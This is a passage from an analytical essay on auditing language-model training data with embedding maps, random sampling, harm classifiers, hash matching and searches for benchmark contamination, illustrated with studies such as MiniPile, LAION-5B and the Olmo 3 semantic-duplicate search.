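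He then repeated the analysis and judged that the picture looked more or less like Piper's. With Da's scaling, he joked, "maybe it looks completely unlike it!" Comparing two scatterplots by eye can't settle a dispute like this one, and an auditor has the same problem when comparing two embedding maps by eye to decide whether filtering changed a corpus.

**Multiple comparisons.** Matthew Jockers and Gabi Kirilloff studied which verbs novelists use with "he" and "she". Da accused them of presenting a null result as a finding, and said that such studies must correct for testing many words at once. She was right that they must, because if a scholar tests 1,000 words at the 5% level and none of them really differs, about 50 will still appear to. But she did not run the correction. Schmidt ran a similar one and found that 81% of the verbs still differed significantly, which contradicts Da's conclusion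 about this study. An auditor who compares hundreds of clusters across two corpora and reports only the largest differences is likely to report some that arose by chance.

Da reran Goldstone and Underwood's topic model and got different topics. Schmidt replied that she had used different software, which fits the model in another way, and seemed not to have tuned it. He also accused her of feeding it the wrong kind of word weights, but withdrew this after Goldstone pointed out a setting in her code. In the Critical Inquiry debate, Underwood said that varying results are a basic premise of topic modelling and that all the authors Da cited had acknowledged this.

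Da replied that she objected to the topics' fragility, since removing one document in a hundred changed them. Her objection partly holds, and the German court study supports it. But her test doesn't show that a well-tuned model would have changed as much, or that the broad trends would have changed at all. The corresponding error in an audit is reporting a cluster without checking whether it reappears when a few documents are left out.

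Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So trained a classifier to distinguish English haiku from other poems. Da tried it on English translations of Chinese couplets and on Japanese poems older than the haiku, and it classified some of these as haiku. Long and So objected that the comparison ignored the history of the form, which they had described at length, but they did not dispute the misclassifications. Da seems right that a classifier tested only against very different poems may be unable to tell haiku from similar ones. An auditor would make the same mistake by testing a detector for poison recipes against hotel reviews instead of safety warnings.

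Martin Paul Eve, whom Da had treated mildly, partly supported her broader complaint that the robust results are obvious. He had retyped David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas* and analysed its language by computer (Eve 2019, *digital ways of looking*). Da remarked that this showed only that the detective section repeats characters' names, and Eve thought this a fair description of the article. But the analysis also led him to notice that only one section is in the present tense, which he then confirmed by reading. He could have noticed this without a computer but hadn't. Audit findings are often similar, since a corrupted page is obvious once somebody opens it.

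Eve could check his ideas against a single book, but with a large collection it is easier to find a pattern that isn't there. Mark Algee-Hewitt, another scholar in the debate, defended exploring without a hypothesis, arguing that people who start with one can pick the examples that support it. Da replied that a tool that lacks the power to investigate a question is no use for exploring it either. She added in *Critical Response III. On EDA, Complexity, and Redundancy* (2020) that weak arguments in the field had become impossible to falsify.

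Underwood had already recognised part of this problem, warning that anyone who searches a large body of evidence for something interesting risks cherry-picking (Post45, *Ted Underwood, Distant Horizons*, 2019). He recommended starting with a hypothesis and devising a test for it. After repeating an earlier study of changes in the language of fiction, he added biographies for comparison and found that their language had not changed in the same way. This let him ask how fiction in particular had changed.

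Auditors can't always start with a hypothesis, since they browse a map partly to find one. But they shouldn't cite the documents that suggested a pattern as proof of it. They can instead test the pattern on documents they haven't looked at, preferably with readers who don't know which ones came from the suspicious region.

### What the collection leaves out

All these methods describe the collection, but historians usually want to know about the past. The contents of a digitised archive depend on what publishers printed, which copies libraries kept, and which of those somebody scanned, so they are not a random sample of what people wrote.

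In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) found that scientific texts made up a growing part of Google Books, a very large collection of scanned books, during the twentieth century. A word common in scientific writing could therefore become more frequent overall even if no kind of writer used it more. The collection also has roughly one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts the same as a book that nobody read. The growth of scientific writing affected even the first version of the English fiction data, though it affected a later version much less.

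Suppose, for example, that the word "figure" occurs 100 times per million words in fiction and 1,000 times per million in science, and that neither rate changes over time.

| Share of fiction | Share of science | "Figure" per million words overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90 + 100 = 190 |
| 60% | 40% | 60 + 400 = 460 |

The word becomes more than twice as common entirely because the mix of sources changes. An auditor could make the same mistake with web pages by concluding that people have become more interested in medicine when the crawler has only started visiting more medical websites. Charting each source separately would reveal the mistake.

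Katherine Bode, a scholar of literature and digital collections, thinks that computational critics have neglected the problem. In the Critical Inquiry debate, she argued that they prize statistical models over the work of building a collection, and that they rely on platforms that favour dominant literatures and cultures, such as Google Books and the shared digital library HathiTrust. She quoted Underwood, who had called some debates about corpus construction "well-intentioned red herrings". Underwood called an earlier article of hers exemplary, although it criticised his data.

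Bode offers an alternative in a 2018 book, for which she studied about 10,000 novels and novellas in digitised nineteenth-century Australian newspapers. A historian who relied on scanned books would miss any that were never published as books. She based her approach on the scholarly edition, in which editors document the sources of a text and their own decisions about it. For training data, the equivalent would be a record of where each document came from and the rules under which it was kept. A more elaborate model of the surviving documents can't supply this information.

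The analogy with audits fails here because an auditor can have the whole corpus. If a developer has released every document used in training, a growing share of scientific texts is a fact about the training data, not a distortion caused by lost or unscanned documents. An auditor who can map only some of the documents can draw them at random and calculate the likely error, whereas a historian can't randomly sample all published novels because some weren't kept.

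Auditors, however, lack the prior knowledge that literary historians have of their material. Schmidt could see that something was wrong with the Mark Twain topic because he recognised the subjects from a few words, and scholars of *PMLA* could compare a model with a history they already knew. Nobody knows 3.87 billion documents that well, so an auditor has to use random samples and counts over the whole corpus instead.

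The auditor is also closer to the historian's position when the released files are incomplete. Some developers publish only part of their data, or publish the pool of documents but not the final mixture. Pages that a filter deleted before release are like the novels that nobody kept, because the corpus alone can't show what they contained. To judge what is missing, an auditor needs the documents from before filtering or a reference distribution for what the corpus should contain.

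## Finding harmful and corrupted documents

Most of the faults people have found in training data using embedding maps affect large groups of similar documents, such as broken pages, near-copies or one-word answers. Pornography often forms a visible group too. Much other harmful text is scattered among ordinary documents, so auditors need random samples, classifiers or lists of known material to find it.

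### Corrupted text in Obelics

Duderstadt and colleagues filtered their Obelics map by the loss of Idefics, the model trained on the same data, and found that points with high loss tended to concentrate in distinct clusters. The documents in one cluster, which Atlas had titled "Downloadable book", seemed grammatical but made no sense, which would explain why the model had trouble predicting them.

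Several documents in a low-loss cluster had a different fault. A preprocessing error had left in a placeholder that software should have replaced with an end-of-document marker. The loss was probably low because a model quickly learns to predict a string that appears many times.

The title "Downloadable book" didn't indicate a problem, but the loss did, because it is calculated from the model's predictions and not from the embeddings. A high or low loss doesn't prove that a document is faulty, since a poem may also have a high loss and a standard legal notice a low one, so somebody still has to read the documents. Colouring a map by loss also requires a trained model, and Idefics had already learned from these pages by the time anyone noticed them. A developer could look for such pages earlier by training a small model on a sample.

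The team also highlighted every document containing the word "race". The matches fell into several regions of the map, including politics and Formula 1. An auditor looking for sensitive material could read the political documents and skip the ones about Formula 1, while a plain word search would return them all in one list.

The whitepaper doesn't report how common these faults are or measure recall, so nobody knows how many others the map missed. Counting the placeholder would have been easy, because a text search for a known string can find every copy in the corpus, including those in documents that aren't on the map.

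### Clusters dropped from the Pile

In *The MiniPile Challenge for Data-Efficient Language Models*, Kaddour (2023) made a small version of the Pile for researchers with little computing power by deleting whole clusters of documents. Kaddour embedded every document with E5-Large and ran k-means with 220 clusters, ten for each of the Pile's 22 sources. Kaddour then looked at the five documents closest to each cluster's centre and the five furthest from it, and used those ten to decide whether to keep the cluster. In total, Kaddour inspected 2,200 documents from a corpus of 825 gigabytes.

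Kaddour dropped 38 clusters, which contained near-duplicates (such as pages repeating "add your own caption"), pornography, website navigation bars, product specifications and long lists of names. Only the pornography was harmful in the usual sense. Kaddour removed the near-duplicates because repetition makes models worse, and the navigation bars, specifications and lists of names because they consist of obscure facts that even large models struggle to learn.

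The resulting corpus, MiniPile, has a million training documents. BERT and T5 models trained on it scored only 1.9% and 2.5% lower on standard benchmarks than versions trained on 2.6 and 745 times as much data. This suggests the remaining text is useful for training. It doesn't show that dropping the 38 clusters helped, because Kaddour didn't train a model with them left in. Nobody measured how much pornography remained in the other 182 clusters, either.

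Kaddour calls the ten-document check "a rough estimate" and accepts that it may have excluded some valuable text. For an audit, keeping a cluster with a minority of harmful documents is a more serious error.

### Pruning fine-tuning data

In March 2023, Nomic used Atlas to clean the training data for its chatbot GPT4All. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues report that the team collected about a million answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, each paired with its prompt. They removed pairs in which the model had failed to respond or had produced malformed output, which left 806,199. On the map, many pairs with prompts from P3, a public collection, were nearly identical and formed large round clumps. The team removed all of P3, which cut the remaining data by 46%, to 437,605 pairs.

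A later paper, also titled *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023), explains that many P3 prompts had produced one-word answers. It also points out that the clumps no longer appear on the map, but that was bound to happen once their source was removed. The finished chatbot predicted a set of test answers better than a rival did, but the team reports no model trained on the uncurated pairs, so this result can't show how much the curation contributed. One-word answers are not necessarily wrong, but they were a poor fit for a chatbot meant to hold conversations.

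De Dampierre, Mogoutov and Baumard (2024), in *Towards Transparency*, pruned preference data, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Their dataset had about 12,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer from GPT-4 and a rejected one from the weaker model LLaMA. Using their own tool, Bunka, they found 30 topics in the preferred answers and 30 in the rejected ones, and described each by its ten most specific terms. They treated topics with at least two terms in common as the same, which left 13 of GPT-4's topics with no counterpart in LLaMA's answers. They kept only the prompts for those 13 topics, about a sixth of the data.

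A model fine-tuned on this sixth beat one fine-tuned on everything on most benchmarks, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team doesn't report a comparison with a random sixth, so the improvement may have come from using less data rather than from choosing those topics. The choice also depends on the embedding model. When de Dampierre and colleagues clustered a different set of prompts with several embedding models, the clusters from the two highest-ranked models had an agreement score of only 0.42, where 1 means identical clusters. Bunka also selected by topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether this method can find harmful answers.

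### Why maps find these faults

The broken pages in Obelics, the repeated captions in the Pile and the one-word answers in P3 arose because a program, a template or a type of prompt produced the same sort of text many times. These documents lie close together, and there are enough of them to form their own cluster even when the clusters are large. Pornography is more varied, but it also clusters because its vocabulary and subject are distinctive.

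A fault is easy to recognise when nearly every document in a cluster has it. If nine out of ten documents are faulty, a random sample of two will include at least one faulty document 99% of the time. The cluster's keywords, title and average loss will also reflect the fault.

An embedding map can miss abuse in an ordinary forum. Suppose a thread about fishing has 50 posts and one of them threatens another member. If the corpus stores the thread as one document, its embedding will mostly reflect fishing. If it stores each post separately, the threat may be a short reply such as "I know where you live", which sounds harmless without the argument before it. Even if the threat's embedding were an outlier, it might not appear as a lone dot, because t-SNE and UMAP can hide outliers.

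Abusive posts on the social network Bluesky are often replies. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 10.6 million labels that the network's default moderation system applied to posts in 2025. Replies made up 96% of the posts labelled "rude" and 79% of those labelled "threat", whereas more than 90% of the posts labelled as pornography started a thread. The median time to apply a label was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness, which the team interprets as a sign that people were more involved in decisions about rudeness.

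The system's labels were also much more accurate than they were complete. Singh and colleagues agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But when they read 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the system had labelled, a recall of only 22%. The recall figure is imprecise because it depends on how many harmful posts that one sample happened to contain.

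### How many documents an auditor has to read

Random reading can find scattered harm because it doesn't depend on similarity, but it requires a large sample. If a share p of the documents is harmful, the chance that n random documents include none of them is

chance of no hits = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the documents in a cluster are harmful, an auditor who reads ten at random has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no harmful ones, and will therefore usually conclude that the cluster is clean.

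| Share of harmful documents | Chance that ten random reads miss them all | Reads needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, if 1% of a corpus is harmful, 300 random documents will contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time. An auditor who reads 300 documents and finds none harmful can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the harmful share is below about 1%. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that could still mean up to a million harmful ones. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n reads with no harmful documents is 3 ÷ n. Checking each of Kaddour's 220 clusters to the 1% level would take 66,000 reads, or 1,100 hours at one minute each.

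A random sample that contains harmful documents also gives only a rough estimate of their prevalence. For example, if 12 documents in a random sample of 300 are harmful, the estimated prevalence is 4%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

**Documents near the centre.** These calculations apply only if every document has the same chance of selection. Many tools show the documents nearest a cluster's centre, which are a poor substitute for a random sample because they are chosen for being typical. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 documents, 500 of which are harmful and lie at a middling distance from the centre. An auditor who read ten documents at random would have a 40% chance of finding at least one harmful document. Reading the five nearest and five furthest documents, as in Kaddour's method, would find none, however often the auditor repeated the check.

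The nearest documents may also be near-copies of each other, so an auditor who reads five learns little more than from reading one. The furthest documents can make a good cluster look bad. If the five furthest are pornographic, a developer might delete thousands of harmless pages because of them. Reading the nearest and furthest documents is a reasonable way to learn what a cluster contains, but not what percentage of it is harmful or corrupted.

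**Weighted samples.** An auditor can sample suspicious documents more heavily and still get a valid estimate of how common harmful documents are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system for posts on an online platform. Risk scores from existing classifiers help determine which posts are sampled, but posts with low scores can still be selected. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the estimate corrects for their unequal chances of selection.

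The same approach would work with suspicious clusters in place of risk scores. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents in suspicious clusters and 990,000 elsewhere, and an auditor reads a random 500 from each group. If 100 of the 500 suspicious documents are harmful, the estimate for those clusters is 2,000 harmful documents. If only one of the other 500 is harmful, the estimate for the rest of the corpus is still 1,980. The estimated total is 3,980, or 0.4% of the corpus, and about half of it depends on a single document. The auditor should therefore spend any remaining time reading more documents from the parts of the map that look harmless.

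### Classifiers

A classifier scores each document separately, so it can find harmful documents that don't resemble each other. Running one on a huge corpus is practical. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports scoring about 1.15 trillion tokens from the Olmo 3 training mix in 579 GPU hours. The classifier rated 4.7% of the documents, not counting duplicates, as at least moderately harmful. If the same share applies to all 3.87 billion documents, about 180 million are harmful by that standard.

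In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) studied a million English pages from each of the web corpora Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They distinguish "toxic" pages, which promote or enable harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss the same subjects without doing so. For instance, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while a policy debate about drug laws is topical. They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o to sort the pages. The table gives the share of pages in each toxic category. A page can belong to several categories, so the shares don't add up to the totals.

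| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4 and FineWeb are filtered versions of Common Crawl. They contain much less sexual material, which has recognisable vocabulary, but a larger share of misinformation and similar content. FineWeb also has nearly three pages that discuss harmful subjects without being toxic for every toxic page. A developer who deleted every map region about those subjects would mostly remove news, health advice and other legitimate discussion.

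**Accuracy.** Two experts labelled 491 pages to test the prompt. On toxic pages, it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. The prompt's recall was highest for sexual content (0.87) and much lower for hate and violence (0.61) and ideological harm (0.57). Many of the errors were on pages that reported hateful statements without endorsing them, so the prompt also had difficulty distinguishing use from mention.

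The true recall may be lower, because the test set was unlikely to include harmful pages that GPT-4o had overlooked. Mendu and colleagues first had GPT-4o pick about 50,000 possibly harmful pages out of a million, then selected the test pages mainly from these. They had checked this first step on about 200 pages found through search engines, and GPT-4o caught every harmful one, but such pages are probably easier to recognise than a threat in a thread about fishing.

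The team also trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, which takes less compute to run. Its precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81 measure agreement with the prompt's labels rather than with human judgments, so it can score well while repeating the prompt's mistakes. It found only 44% of the pages that the prompt had labelled toxic for hate and violence. It also truncates pages after 1,024 tokens.

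**What counts as harmful.** The share of documents found harmful depends heavily on the definition of harm. Mendu and colleagues found 2.1% of C4 toxic. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 0.01% with a word list and 5.75% with a classifier. The word-list figure is low because the makers of C4 had already used a similar list to remove pages. The classifier figure includes every document with at least one sentence flagged as toxic, which increases the effect of errors. If a classifier wrongly flags one sentence in a thousand, about 5% of 50-sentence documents will appear toxic even if none of them are.

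Classifiers also disagree about individual texts. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention named people. Of the sentences flagged by a classifier used for the Dolma corpus, only 35.8% were also flagged by the one used for the Pile. Filters for text quality were no substitute for harm classifiers, since one that favours pages similar to those linked in popular Reddit posts removed 45% of all sentences but left 69.3% of those that other filters flagged as harmful.

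False alarms can affect some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters, including a list of sexual words. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, this list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators said they would keep 88.5% of the filtered sentences in a sample of 500. That figure overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. But some mistakes were obvious. For example, one filter flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

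A map can help people review the documents a classifier has flagged. Singh and colleagues clustered the posts that Bluesky had labelled and found more specific kinds of harm within each label, such as death wishes aimed at political leaders. If 5% of the documents in a corpus are harmful, the harmless ones determine most of the clusters, so a separate map of the flagged documents is more likely to show different kinds of harm and recurring false alarms. However, the separate map can't include harmful documents that the classifier missed.

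### Matching against known material

The most reliable way to find a harmful document is to match it against a known copy. For images, investigators compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or slightly edited ones. For web text, a simpler equivalent is a blocklist of websites.

In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported illegal images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that helped to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel combined both kinds of hash matching with classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches, and found many hundreds of known images as well as new candidates that outside organisations then verified. Embeddings were useful here for searching from a specific starting point, which is different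 from browsing a map in the hope of noticing something.

LAION, the non-profit that created the dataset, took it offline, Fortune (2023) reported. In August 2024, it released a version cleaned using lists of links and hashes from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that the cleaning removed 2,236 links, about one for every 2.6 million of the dataset's 5.8 billion images. A random sample of a million images would have contained none of them about two-thirds of the time, so the cleaning could not have relied on random sampling.

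Matching has a serious limit, because it can find only material that is already known. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for training, and removed them before using the data. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, all of Amazon's reports came from matches with a database of known material. Amazon said that none of the items it reported were AI-generated, but newly made images would not have been in the database, so the lack of matches is not evidence that the data contained no AI-generated images.

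## Finding benchmark questions in training data

An auditor looking for benchmark questions already has their text, so they can search for it instead of browsing. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. An exact duplicate is a training item whose text is the same, or nearly the same, as a test item's. A semantic duplicate has the same substance but different wording. Software can find exact duplicates with little compute, even in trillions of tokens. To find semantic duplicates, an auditor needs embeddings to pick out candidates, and then a person or a language model to read them.

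### N-gram matching

N-gram matching finds copies by looking for shared runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A simple version calculates

overlap = runs that also occur in the training document ÷ all runs in the test item

Suppose a test question begins "A farmer has twelve hens and each hen lays five eggs a week". These 13 words contain nine runs of five consecutive words. A web page with the same text, but with "farmer" changed to "woman", still contains seven of the nine, an overlap of 78%. Another page has "Twelve hens live on our farm, and every week each of them produces five eggs". It contains none of the nine, although it sets up the same problem with the same answer. A German translation would also score zero. Shorter runs don't help much. The paraphrase shares two runs of two words with the original, "twelve hens" and "five eggs", but an unrelated page about poultry might contain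 them too.

*K2-Horizon* describes a recent use of this method on a very large corpus. The software searches the training documents for runs of eight tokens from each test item. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs and requiring a closer match for short items. The team removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher against any of the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. This removed 88,625 documents, with two datasets still unfinished. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, accounted for 84.6% of the matches. Only 24 documents matched MBPP+, a benchmark of simple Python exercises.

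The team acknowledges that this method will not find paraphrased or translated items. This matters because the corpus contains so much synthetic text. The team had a language model write 259 million programming tasks, each based on one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures. On average, tasks based on the same concept shared only 1% of their 5-grams. The team presents this as evidence of diversity, but it also means that n-gram matching would rarely detect a task that repeated a benchmark exercise in other words.

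Most developers have searched for benchmark questions by comparing text rather than meaning. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, surveyed nine model releases and found that every method described in any detail worked this way. Google mentioned a semantic method for Gemini 2.5, one of the nine, but gave no details.

### The search of Olmo 3

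Spiesberger and colleagues then searched for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3. They embedded all the post-training data, which includes about 2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They couldn't feasibly embed the full pretraining corpus, so they took a 1% sample of it and of the more carefully chosen text that followed it in training. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts.

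For each test item, the team calculated the cosine similarity to every embedded text and selected up to 100 close matches from each dataset. One version used the 100 closest matches, and another used a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then classified each pair as a duplicate or not and produced a reason and a confidence score.

| Benchmark | Test items | Found in the Olmo 3 data |
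|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 simple Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
| CodeForces | 468 competitive programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 76% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic puzzles | Exact duplicates of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries | None |

Olmo 3's developers worked hard to filter out duplicates, but standard methods miss semantic ones. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of ZebraLogic test puzzles, which an ordinary n-gram search should have caught. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, probably because it trained on these puzzles. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where the team found no duplicates.

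The result for MuSR is strong for the post-training data, which the team embedded in full, but weak for the pretraining data. If the pretraining corpus contained ten duplicates of a test item, a 1% sample would include none of them about 90% of the time.

### What the judge counted as a duplicate

The figures for the two programming benchmarks depend on a broad definition of a semantic duplicate. The team had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type.

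| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

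A C++ function in the training data that calculates the volume of a sphere clearly duplicates an MBPP exercise that asks for the same function in Python. Other pairs are more debatable. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string, and the matching training item asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both once each 0 becomes +1 and each 1 becomes −1, but a programmer has to notice that. Some people would call training on such an item ordinary learning rather than contamination.

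For CodeForces, the final check was whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. A stricter definition would exclude many of the pairs and probably lower the 76% figure. The table can't show by how much, because one CodeForces problem may have several duplicates of different types.

### The judge's errors

Embedding similarity alone can't identify duplicates. Among 128,408 pairs, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would still flag many pairs that aren't duplicates and miss all the duplicates below it.

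To test the judge, the team labelled a small set of pairs by hand and had the judge assess each one ten times. On CodeForces, it missed 30.4% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted 4.3% of the partial matches, in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem, and none of the unrelated pairs. On MBPP, it missed 16.5% of the special cases and wrongly accepted 5.5% of the partial matches and 4.5% of the unrelated pairs.

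The 4.5% false-alarm rate could cause trouble in a search that checks many matches for each test item, because an item with no duplicates would still have a 99% chance of at least one false hit in 100 matches. However, the team found duplicates for 90% of MBPP items when it considered only the closest matches, and false alarms can't explain that. The 4.5% is also a rough estimate from 20 pairs, and it is probably too high for most unrelated texts, since the judge accepted fewer than 1% of low-similarity pairs. The evidence that MBPP has many duplicates is therefore solid, but it is less certain that every item has one.

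The team also trained smaller classifiers on the judge's labels and suggests that developers could use such models as filters. The MBPP classifier had 97.7% precision and 89.3% recall, measured against the judge, on a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. Duplicates are much rarer in real training data. If 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates of a given exercise and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 5%. Random documents are probably easier to reject than the test pairs, but it still makes sense to retrieve close matches first and classify only those.

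### Test items in a dense region of a map

If a benchmark's questions land in a dense region of programming exercises on an embedding map, this mainly shows that the corpus contains many similar exercises, rather than copies of the questions. Even when the corpus does contain a duplicate, it is often not the closest document. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, although about three-quarters had one among the closest 100. Projecting the embeddings to two dimensions may also change which documents appear closest.

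Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether close neighbours help a model as much as duplicates do. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and measured the model's accuracy on the other half. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on texts from the Olmo 3 corpus that were very similar to the test items but not duplicates.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
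| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Close neighbours, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

The close neighbours did not clearly improve results on any benchmark, and on ZebraLogic they made the model much worse. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR by about 20 percentage points, even on mysteries with no duplicates in the training data. Accuracy on another set of detective stories did not improve. The team calls this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at related tasks. The evidence for this is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the other stories, and a test that hard might not show a real improvement.

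Results on the other two benchmarks were weaker. Semantic duplicates did not help with ZebraLogic, half of which the model had already seen. On MBPP, they raised the score by 7.2 points, with a wide margin of error. The same training also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have also learned some programming from the MBPP duplicates.

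The comparison with close neighbours isn't perfectly fair either. For MuSR, the team generated the semantic duplicates from the benchmark's own story plans and used a stronger model to write out the reasoning. The close neighbours came from the corpus and had neither advantage, so part of the gap may be due to format. Even so, the experiment doesn't justify treating nearby exercises as contamination without reading them.

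Translated text raises the same problem. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on English web pages translated into other languages scored better on standard benchmarks than models trained on text originally written in those languages. For most benchmarks, the test items also had more of the translated documents among their nearest neighbours. The team warns that this doesn't establish why the scores were higher. They removed n-gram matches from the English source and found that these did not explain the gains, but that check could not rule out paraphrased questions.

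A test item in a sparse part of the map can still be contaminated. One duplicate in the training data is enough, and a single extra dot does not make a region look dense.

### Why searching works better than browsing

About 40% of the random MBPP matches that the team drew from the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. The team therefore estimates that about 4 in 10,000 training items (0.1% × 40%) are duplicates of any given MBPP exercise. A map of a million items would then contain about 400 duplicates of one exercise, spread among thousands of exercises on similar subjects.

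Suppose a region of the map holds 20,000 Python exercises, and 400 of them duplicate questions from a benchmark of 257. The duplicates make up 2% of the region, so an auditor who reads ten exercises at random has an 82% chance of finding none. Unlike corrupted pages, the duplicates share no obvious fault, and a title such as "Python exercises" would be accurate for the whole region. The auditor would also have to compare each exercise with all 257 benchmark questions, because an exercise is suspicious only if it resembles a particular one.

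A nearest-neighbour search ranks the million training items by their similarity to a test item. The closest 0.1% is a list of 1,000 items, about 400 of which are duplicates. An auditor who reads ten items from this list at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one duplicate. Software can repeat the search for every test item without anyone looking at a map.

The estimate of 4 in 10,000 may be too high. If it held for all 257 exercises, and few training items matched more than one of them, about a tenth of the training data would be MBPP duplicates. That is implausible for a general web corpus, though less so for fine-tuning data with many programming exercises. Elsewhere, the team reports "tens to one hundred" duplicates per exercise in the entire dataset, a far lower rate. The team may have counted only the duplicates it confirmed, since the judge saw only a small fraction of the texts.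 If the lower figure is right, a random million-point map would usually contain no duplicates of a given exercise, and browsing would be even less useful.

Some developers have started to use embeddings to search for benchmark questions in their training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a system that checks fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data with both n-gram matching and embeddings. The system cuts the training items and benchmark questions into overlapping 512-byte windows and uses the highest similarity between any two windows, so the text around a copied question in a long prompt doesn't lower its score. For each question, it selects the 20 best candidates and a few extras. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then decides whether those with enough overlap or a similarity of at least 0.75 are contaminated. This should find many paraphrases that n-gram matching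 misses. But if a question has hundreds of duplicates in the data, a list of about 20 candidates will miss most of them unless the developer repeats the search after each removal.

### How much contamination matters

Contaminated training data doesn't always inflate benchmark scores. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data and compared the models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on unseen questions. They measured the amount of training against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per model parameter. For a model with 774 million parameters trained on that amount, four copies of each question raised accuracy from 49% to 65%.

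The advantage faded with more training on new text. The team gave a smaller model up to 144 copies of each question early on, then trained it on clean text for five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, it was no more accurate on the copied questions than on the others. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, four copies raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of the gain vanished after 13% of the remaining training. Many recent models train for much longer than this. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, for instance, trained on over 100 times the Chinchilla amount.

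The forgetting stalled when the model repeated the same text instead of seeing new text. Questions spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect than those concentrated at the beginning or end, and duplicates in a web corpus are probably spread out too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also observed forgetting, but questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage. So did questions with the fewest copies, but not those in between, so the team suspects that the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

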